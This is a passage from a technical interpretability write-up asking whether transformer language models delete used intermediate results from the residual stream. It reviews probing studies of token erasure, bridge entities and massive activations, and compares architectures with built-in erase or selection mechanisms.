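1. Run the model normally and record the early write b, along with its projection ratio before and after the suspected removal.
2. Run the model again and add the missing part of b to the stream just after the removal. For L0H2, this would be about 0.88b, which returns the write to its old strength.
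3. Run it once more, adding a random vector of the same length instead, and repeat this with many random vectors.
4. Compare what later components write, and the model's loss, in all three conditions.

The random vectors are needed because almost any addition disturbs a model. They should also have the same dot product with the stream as the restored part of b. Otherwise, the two additions would change the stream's length by different amounts, and normalisation would affect the comparison.

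Suppose the restored vector has length 3 in a 768-dimensional stream, and a later component writes a new value of 5 along the same direction. A component that reads this direction gets 8 instead of 5. A random vector of length 3 would typically shift the reading by only about 0.11. Such a large difference between the two shifts would show that the old write interferes with the new one.

If the model deletes a write to free space for later ones, restoring it should do the most harm on texts where later components write along the same directions. Restoring it could also do harm when no later component writes along those directions, because a component that reads from them might use the old value as if it were current. That would be a reason to delete the write even if the stream had unlimited room.

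| Restored write | Random vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | The model has room to spare |
| Harm | Equal harm | Any extra vector of this length crowds the stream |
| Harm mainly where later components reuse the direction | Little harm | The removal frees room that the model uses |
| Harm whether or not they reuse it | Little harm | Later components mistake the old value for a current one |
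| Better predictions | No improvement | The removal had cost the model useful information |

The experimenter can exclude the restored write's direct effect on the logits by subtracting the write again just before the final normalisation, as in the test suggested for L0H2.

Later components may also remove the restored write, as some did in GELU-4L, in which case a small change in the loss would understate the harm the write could do. Measuring the write's projection ratio after every layer would show whether it is being removed. Adding the write back in steps, as in the dose tests, would show whether the harm grows steadily or appears only above a certain strength.

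## What happens to intermediate results after use

If a model manages its memory, an intermediate result should disappear from the residual stream soon after later layers have used it. The best-known apparent example is that some language models lose information about a word's individual tokens after combining them into a representation of the whole word.

### Word pieces that probes lose

Tokenizers split less common words into tokens that mean little by themselves. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model combines these tokens mainly at the last token's position, because earlier positions have no access to the whole word.

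In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether the residual stream at a word's last token still reveals which tokens make up the word. They trained linear probes for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 428,000 tokens of text from the Pile. Separate probes predicted the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. For each model, they then applied the probes to names in more than 5,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and to multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles.

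At the last token of a multi-token name or word, the probes became unable to recover either the current token or the preceding ones within the early layers. Their accuracy declined more gradually over ordinary text. When a name was a single token, the probes could still recover the token before it almost every time, so the loss seems connected to combining several tokens into one name or word.

Feucht and colleagues used this loss to find sequences that the model treats as units. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, their erasure score is

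ψ = (δ(q, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)) / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at offset i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and offsets of −1 and −2. A term is added if the token at that offset is inside the sequence and subtracted if the token comes before the sequence.

The score produced a list of about 1,800 sequences from the Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but the list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were such words or entities, and many of the others were longer phrases.

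The score also measures more than forgetting. For a two-token word it has five terms, and only two of them concern the word's own tokens. Those two terms can contribute at most 2/5, or 0.4, which happens if both tokens go from certain to unreadable. But "storm", as two tokens, scored 0.716 in Llama-2-7b. At least 0.316 of that must come from the terms with minus signs, so the tokens before "storm" must have become easier to read by layer 9.

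### Deletion or a change of format

If the stream keeps only a vector for "northeastern", the information about its individual tokens counts as deleted, even though a reader who knows the word could work them out. If the stream keeps that information along different directions, the model has only moved it. A probe trained on ordinary text could fail in both cases, because it learns the format that most tokens use. Feucht and colleagues checked that the test sequences were about as rare in the probes' training data as other sequences, which makes unfamiliarity an unlikely cause of the probes' failure but doesn't rule out a change of format.

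A better test would be to train a probe only on last pieces and evaluate it on words it had never seen, so that it could not have memorised their tokens. It could then succeed only if the pieces themselves had a consistent format.

The timing is consistent with deletion after use. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, so that they could compare the result with the model's usual representation of the word. They then copied activations from splits that the model had reassembled well into splits that it had not. When two words differed only in their first piece, copying the attention output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between them. Copying the MLP output in the same layer closed the same share of the gap when the words differed only in their last piece.

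For two-piece words, the stream at the last piece contained enough information by layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. Six-piece words took until layer 6. The model has therefore mostly combined the pieces before layer 9, where the second reading for the erasure score is taken. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, though words that a tokenizer always splits may behave differently.

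One of their examples suggests how removal could help. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. A leftover "d" could cause this error, but so could a failure to build the word. Subtracting the "d" embedding from the stream after the early layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

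*From Tokens to Words* (2024) identified the MLP layers whose writes decode to the whole word and set those writes to zero. The model then reconstructed far fewer words, whereas zeroing the same number of random MLP layers had almost no effect. The same ablation could test whether building the word also clears its pieces. If the pieces stayed readable in the ablated runs, those layers would probably be responsible for both.

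Other results suggest that much of the lost information remains available to the model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words. When "waxwing" appears again, split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", these heads can raise the probability of "ax" at the token before the word. They attend mainly to "wing" in the earlier occurrence, so they can probably recover "ax" from a position where the probes would no longer detect it. However, the heads could do this using a vector for the whole word, even if the model had deleted the information about its individual tokens.

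Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found more direct evidence that spelling survives. They summed the OV matrices of 80 heads that copy exact tokens and applied the sum to Llama-2-7b's residual stream at the last token of each word. In the transformed vectors, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing". For tasks that change a word's spelling, this arithmetic worked better on the transformed vectors than on the raw stream. But the results combine single-token and multi-token words, so they do not show that the heads can read the lost pieces.

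These results make it more likely that the information changes format than that it is lost completely. None of the experiments identifies a component that subtracts the pieces. Dilution could also contribute if the model writes unusually large vectors at the last piece, where it collects facts about a name.

When ordinary tokens seem to disappear also depends on the method used to read them. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) reports that tokens in OPT become easier to recover up to the middle layers and harder after that. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decodes the stream directly into tokens. In its model, layers 0 to 6 match the input token, layers 21 to 26 match the next token, and the layers between give nothing meaningful. The two papers study different models, but a token that direct decoding cannot find in the middle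 layers may still be easy to recover with another method.

### Used results in a sorting transformer

A small transformer trained to sort numbers allows a cleaner test, because its final residual stream is the sum of only five vectors: the embedding and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLPs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* examines 17 such models that need both attention layers. The researchers applied the subtraction test described earlier to two of these outputs and recorded how often the model still chose the same next number.

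| Output subtracted | When | How often the choice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | After the first MLP has read it | At least 98.5% in all 17 models |
| First MLP | Just before the final normalisation | At least 91% in 12 models, 2% to 47% in the other five |

The researchers describe the first attention output as "discarded" once the MLP has used it, but they removed it themselves. The trained models seem to have left it in place.

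This is an inference, because the test doesn't measure whether the MLP had already cancelled the attention output. Suppose the attention layer writes (3, 0) and the MLP writes (−3, 2). The stream then contains (0, 2), and subtracting the attention output changes it to (−3, 2). If later components ignore the first axis, the answer stays the same whether or not the model had deleted anything. The projection ratio of the MLP's output on the attention output would show whether the MLP had cancelled it.

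Another experiment on these models shows why a leftover might do no harm. The researchers gave the second attention layer only the first MLP's output, without the embedding or the first attention output. Sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05% in 13 of the 15 models tested. The second attention layer therefore hardly uses the older vectors, so removing them from its input would help little.

The five exceptions in the second subtraction test are not cases of deletion either, because the final prediction in these models still depends on information in the first MLP's output that the later outputs do not fully capture. Two of these models were also the exceptions in the experiment on the second attention layer. All five sorted numbers from the two largest ranges in the test, up to 512 or 1,024. These results may not apply to large language models, however, because models with so few components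 may have little need to clear their residual streams.

### Bridge entities in two-step questions

A model can name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country by first working out "Australia" and then "Canberra". Researchers call Australia the bridge entity. The question does not mention it, so the model has to produce it internally.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) provides evidence that the bridge is in the stream when the model needs it. The researchers looked for heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the question supplies it. They then copied the stream from the layer of one such head into another prompt, and the model generated the bridge in English, "Australia", although the original question was in Korean.

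*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) follows both steps across layers with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers. By layer 5, the bridge had a high probability at the position of the first relation (here, "nationality"). After layer 5, the answer's probability rose at the position of the second relation ("capital"). Because the positions differ, the model can write the answer without clearing the bridge to make room.

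Deletion would be more useful if a model worked through several steps at one position. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models that do this for questions with up to four steps. Probes could consistently recover the entities from all the steps only at the last position. Changing an entity affected the answer at particular layers, which were deeper for later steps.

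The model therefore uses each entity over a limited range of layers, but the entity may remain after that, as the coin's outcome does in the toy models. One could test this by comparing the layers where changing an entity affects the answer with the layers where a probe can still read it.

A weak trace of the bridge at the last position would not prove deletion, because the model may never have written the bridge strongly there. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer is easier to decode at the last position than the bridges are, and often appears in an earlier layer. In four-step questions to Llama 3, the final answer even appeared at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge did at the subject.

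*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a cancellation that could be mistaken for deletion. Before a small transformer learns the task, it guesses, and the bridge's contributions cancel when the final attention layer adds up the values it copies. This happens within the layer's output before it reaches the stream, so it removes no earlier write. Once the model has learned the task, the last position copies the bridge from the text and uses it to look up the answer in the final layer.

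The model may also have to re-encode the bridge entity between the two steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) points out that training on a simple two-step task does not force a model to treat an entity in its output as equivalent to the same entity in its input. Adding training examples that map each entity to itself helped models combine the steps.

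If a component adds the input form of "Australia" without subtracting the output form, the stream contains the bridge in both forms. The output form could also make the model answer "Australia" instead of "Canberra". In that case, removing it would be suppression.

### Partial sums

The same question applies to partial results in arithmetic, such as the 7 in 3 + 4 + 5. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the logit lens to study how models do arithmetic. This method can detect a 7 that the model is on course to output, but it may miss a 7 stored in a form that only later layers read.

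After a model computes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, a probe could recover the partial sum, 7, by subtracting 5 from 12, even if the model had deleted the 7. A question such as "Is 3 + 4 greater than 5?" avoids this problem, because "yes" and 5 do not determine the partial sum. The experimenter would still have to block attention to the 3 and the 4, because the model could use them to calculate the 7 again.

### Very large activations

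A few coordinates of the stream reach values far above the rest at certain tokens, typically the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), these values first appear in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last few layers. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear in layer 4.

*House of Cards* (2024) traces these values to the intermediate state of an early MLP. In Mistral-7B, they occur at the special start token if the text begins with it, and otherwise at the first full stop. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that one layer's MLP creates the values and that residual connections then carry them forward.

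Attention or an MLP in the last layers must offset these values, but the totals after each layer do not show which. The values hold little information to delete because, like the constant vectors discussed earlier, they are nearly the same on every text. The late timing would otherwise suit memory management, since most layers have already read the values by then.

The late layers may not read the value's size. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional stream is 1,000 and the others are about 1. Ignoring learned scale factors, normalisation turns the large coordinate into 63.9, and it would turn 2,000 into 64.0. The layers could detect the difference only from the much smaller coordinates, so subtracting a fixed amount would be easier than matching the subtraction to the value's size.

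Removing the large value before the final normalisation could still help. If the 1,000 remained, normalisation would shrink the ordinary coordinates from about 1 to 0.06, so differences between them would have little effect on the logits.

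## Architectures with a built-in way to erase or select

A layer in an ordinary transformer can delete a value from the residual stream only by computing that value and adding its negative. Some newer architectures let a layer erase part of the stream directly, and others let each layer select which earlier writes to read. If ordinary models have difficulty deleting, an easier way to erase should lower the prediction error, and trained models should use it.

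If a built-in eraser adds little, deletion may still be important. An ordinary model's MLPs might already delete well enough, since even imprecise deletion removes most of the noise from leftover information. Lower error in a new architecture is also weak evidence that deletion matters, because the architecture may be easier to train or carry more information between layers. The best test is to remove the erase operation from the new design and keep everything else the same.

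### One step of Deep Delta Learning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replace the usual addition with the delta rule, which corrects a stored value in proportion to its error. Each attention or MLP layer produces a vector as before, but the model keeps only its direction k, scaled to length 1. Two small extra branches compute a target v between 0 and 4 and a gate β between 0 and 2. The new stream is

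x' = x + β (v − k · x) k

The model reads the stream along k, compares the reading with the target, and adds a correction along k. This is a "rank-one" correction because it changes the stream along a single direction. Suppose the stream is (3, 2), the direction is (1, 0) and the target is 1. The reading is 3, so the error is −2:

| Gate β | Correction | New stream | New stream without the erase term |
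|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 1 | (−2, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−1, 2) | (5, 2) |

The model multiplies the old reading by 1 − β and adds βv. When the gate β is 1, the model overwrites the first axis, which ends at 1 whatever it held before. At 2, the reading would land on the opposite side of the target, as far away as it was before. The gate can approach 0 and 2 but never reach them.

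The update reads the raw stream, so unlike an ordinary layer, it can cancel a value exactly. However, a layer can erase only along the direction in which it writes, so it cannot write a result in one direction and clear an old value from another in the same step.

### What the erase term contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained models with the depth and width of GPT-2 Small and Medium on 49 billion tokens each. They also tested a larger stream with four channels, which holds four numbers for every dimension. A small compressor combines the channels into an ordinary vector before each layer reads them. For the smaller size, they trained control models that add βvk without subtracting the old reading:

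| Model | Loss, 124 million parameters | Loss, 354 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 2.8543 | 2.6053 |
| Delta rule, one channel | 2.8482 | 2.6039 |
| One channel, no erasing | 2.8608 | Not tested |
| Delta rule, four channels | 2.8329 | 2.5758 |
| Four channels, no erasing | 2.8406 | Not tested |

Removing the erase term raised the loss by 0.0126 nats with one channel and 0.0077 with four, so erasing helps within this architecture. But the one-channel model without the erase term did worse than the ordinary transformer, so part of the term's benefit only offsets harm from the other changes.

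Those changes may make it harder for a layer to delete by itself. An ordinary layer can vary the length of its output to match the value it cancels. In the control, the model discards that length, and a separate branch sets the size of the write. The 0.0126 is therefore probably larger than the gain an eraser would give an ordinary transformer. The whole one-channel design improved on ordinary addition by only 0.0061 in the smaller model and 0.0014 in the larger one.

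Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. For comparison, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* reports noise of about 0.006 nats between single runs in one of its experiments with 100 million parameters. The one-channel model also trained 12% more slowly than the ordinary one.

The four-channel design has a clearer advantage, but most of it does not come from erasing. Without the erase term, the smaller model kept 0.0137 of its 0.0214 advantage over ordinary addition, or 64%. However, its average accuracy on eight tasks with one worked example each was 47.2% without erasing, below both the full design (49.3%) and the ordinary model (48.6%). When the prompts contained no examples, the full design did no better than the ordinary model, scoring 47.2% against 47.3%.

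The erase term may help for a reason other than removing old information. Subtracting the old reading also limits the growth of the stream's norm, which could make later writes more effective. One could test this with a control that scales down the whole stream at each layer, reducing its norm by as much as erasing would have. If the control did equally well, the benefit would not depend on which direction the model erased.

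### Whether the trained model uses its eraser

Zhang and colleagues measured gates only in a control model without the erase term. Over 16 documents of 1,024 tokens, the average gate was above 1.5 in 12 of the 24 attention and MLP layers. In that model, a large gate only makes the write larger, so these values do not show how often a model with the erase term deletes anything.

Gate values from the full design would also need careful interpretation. Training starts with every gate near 1, so a final value near 1 could mean training hardly changed it. A gate of 1 has no effect if the reading already equals the target, and it erases only noise if no earlier component wrote along k.

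A better measure would be the amount removed, β(k · x), and how much of it came from particular earlier writes. The projection ratio of those writes before and after each update would show this. An experimenter could then test for memory management by setting the erase term to zero at one layer of the trained model and checking whether later layers that write along the same direction make more errors.

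### Selecting earlier outputs instead of deleting them

Attention Residuals, which Chen and colleagues introduced in March 2026, take another approach. The model stores the embedding and every earlier layer's output separately, and each layer receives its own weighted average of them. With v₀ for the embedding and vᵢ for the output of layer i, the input to layer l is

h_l = Σᵢ α_il vᵢ

α_il = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w_l · RMSNorm(vⱼ))

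Here attention layers and MLPs count as separate layers, and both sums run over everything before layer l. The learned vector w_l is the same for every text, but the weights still vary from token to token because they depend on the stored outputs.

Suppose two earlier layers wrote (3, 0) and (0, 2). A layer that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives (2.7, 0.2), while a layer with the weights reversed receives (0.3, 1.8). In an ordinary transformer, both would receive (3, 2). The second layer receives only a tenth of the first write, but no component has removed that write and a third layer can still read it in full, whereas deleting it from a shared stream would remove it for all later layers.

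Selection is less precise than deletion in two ways. One weight applies to a whole write, so a layer cannot keep a useful feature and drop another from the same write. The weights are also always positive, so a layer cannot subtract a vector that all the stored outputs share.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large-scale training. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a block version, which adds up the outputs within each of about eight groups of layers and lets later layers choose among the sums. Later layers can ignore a whole finished block but not a single write within it, so deletion could still be useful there. The block version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. In a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, it improved results on every task tested.

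This design lets layers ignore an early write or recover it at full strength. A weighted average can never be longer than the longest vector in it, so averaging prevents the growth that dilutes old writes in an ordinary stream. Either ability could lower the loss, so these gains do not show that leftover writes had been causing trouble.

To separate these explanations, one could train a version that adds selected old outputs to an ordinary stream using non-negative weights. Its layers could strengthen old writes but not weaken them. If this version achieved the same gain, easier access to old information would be the better explanation. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* reports a similar experiment on an existing model with 8 billion parameters, where a learned gate adds the selected outputs to the intact stream. After further training, the model scored 50.2% on the maths test GSM8K and 34.6%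 on the science test GPQA, compared with 47.0% and 31.5% for a control without the selection. Four other tests showed no clear difference. Unless the gate became negative, these gains came from adding old information back.

### A separate selection for each part of the vector

The multi-head version splits each stored output into slices and weights each slice separately. A layer can then read some features of a stored output and ignore others, provided the two sets lie in different slices.

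Using eight slices lowered the loss relative to an ordinary transformer by 0.061 nats at 100 million parameters, 0.149 at 350 million and 0.140 at a billion. The original version with one set of weights lowered it by nearly as much at the smallest and largest sizes, by 0.060 and 0.134. Using 16 slices lowered it by less than using one, perhaps because finer selection splits features that belong together.

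The results also depend on the training text. On ordinary web text, the original version improved the loss by 0.039 at 100 million parameters but worsened it by 0.105 at a billion. The multi-head version still improved it at every size. The starting weights may have contributed to the original version's failure, because these runs started from random selection weights, whereas the main experiments started with an even average.

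Using eight slices takes no more memory than using one, but both versions have to store and reread the earlier outputs. At a billion parameters, a straightforward implementation needed 47.5 GB, compared with 19.0 GB for the ordinary model. Specialised code reduced memory use to 20.1 GB, but training still ran at 55% of the ordinary speed, so an ordinary model could train for about 1.8 times as many steps in the same time. The researchers estimate that an ordinary model would need about 1.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss, so most or all of the advantage at this size might disappear at equal training time.

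### A memory beside the stream

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, keep the ordinary stream and add a second store of fixed size. Each layer's output goes into this memory under a key, a short vector computed from the stream. Later layers send a query to the memory and add what it returns to their input. The researchers compared this design, Linear Depth Memory, with several others. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

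| Design | Main state kept for each token | Perplexity, 400 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1 vector | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Attention Residuals, full | Every earlier output | 12.35 | Not tested |
| Attention Residuals, block | About 8 block sums and the embedding | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 4 vectors | 12.23 | 9.25 |
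| Linear Depth Memory | 1 vector and a memory the size of 8 | 12.08 | 9.15 |

In a transformer with 48 blocks, full Attention Residuals would have to store up to 97 vectors per token. Linear Depth Memory stores a fixed amount regardless of the model's depth, although it also needs a smaller table of statistics about the keys.

This work directly compares adding with overwriting. Suppose the memory holds 3 under a key and a layer then stores 5 under the same key. With simple addition, the memory returns 8. The delta rule first subtracts what the memory already returns, so the result is 5. The full design instead finds the memory that best fits all the stored pairs, which gives 4 if both pairs count equally and we ignore the design's penalty on large values.

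In shorter training runs with 400 million parameters, replacing this best fit with the delta rule raised perplexity by 0.06, and replacing it with addition raised it by 0.07. The delta rule's ability to overwrite therefore lowered perplexity by only 0.01 relative to addition. The full design also has a forgetting factor that gives older outputs less weight, and switching it off lowered perplexity by 0.01. The ordinary transformer's perplexity was 0.78 higher than the full design's, so almost all of the gain came from the extra memory.

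This is evidence that erasing does not explain the gains, but it concerns the added memory, not the residual stream. The ordinary layers could still delete from the stream. The memory may also have enough room that old entries rarely interfere.

Another ablation cleared the ordinary stream at each layer by replacing it with that layer's output, while the memory still held earlier outputs. Perplexity rose by 0.87, slightly more than when the researchers removed the memory and kept the stream. Clearing the stream at each layer was therefore worse than keeping everything in it, but this does not test selective deletion.

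### Mixing parallel streams

Hyper-connections give a model several residual streams, usually four. Before adding a layer's output, the model mixes the streams with learned weights, which can strengthen or shrink what the streams hold. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-stream hyper-connection model in the same setting as their smaller models. It had no delta rule, but it reached a loss of 2.8364 and achieved 84% of the four-channel delta model's reduction in loss relative to ordinary addition.

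A 2025 successor, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, restricts the mixing further. The weights are never negative, and each row and column of the mixing matrix sums to approximately 1. Suppose two streams hold 3 and 1 along some direction, and each keeps three-quarters of its own value and adds a quarter of the other's. They then hold 2.5 and 1.5. The total is still 4, but the difference has fallen from 2 to 1.

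Mixing of this kind can erase the differences between the streams, but it cannot remove a value from their sum. Constrained hyper-connections nevertheless did better than an ordinary stream at both sizes that González-Martínez and colleagues tested. Their advantage therefore does not require mixing that can erase from the sum, although layers can still delete a value by adding a vector that cancels it.

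### Whether deeper models benefit more

If leftovers crowd the stream, designs that erase or select should help most in deep, narrow models, where more layers write to fewer dimensions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten architectures while keeping the number of parameters at about 400 million:

| Design | Loss with 16 layers, 1,216 dimensions | Loss with 32 layers, 896 dimensions |
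|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention Residuals, full | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The advantage of full Attention Residuals grew from 0.008 to 0.064, and that of hyper-connections from 0.030 to 0.083. We would expect these increases if the argument from limited room is right, but also if late layers in a deep ordinary model have too little influence on a growing stream. Wang and colleagues caution that earlier reports of gains from such designs do not separate easier optimisation from better access to old outputs or extra capacity. Their own comparison controls for model size and training but does not isolate the effect of forgetting.

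The pattern is also inconsistent across related designs. The block version of Attention Residuals did best with 20 layers, and constrained hyper-connections with 24. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, ordinary hyper-connections no longer clearly improved with depth. The one-channel delta model, which tests erasing most directly, doesn't support the pattern either. Its advantage fell when the number of layers doubled from 12 to 24, though its width also increased.

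A more direct test would check whether MLPs delete less when the architecture provides an erase term, as they should if MLPs in a standard transformer use part of their capacity for deletion. One could train matched models with and without the erase term, then compare how strongly their MLPs damp earlier writes relative to unrelated vectors. Less damping of earlier writes in the model with the erase term would suggest that the term does some of the deletion that MLPs otherwise do.
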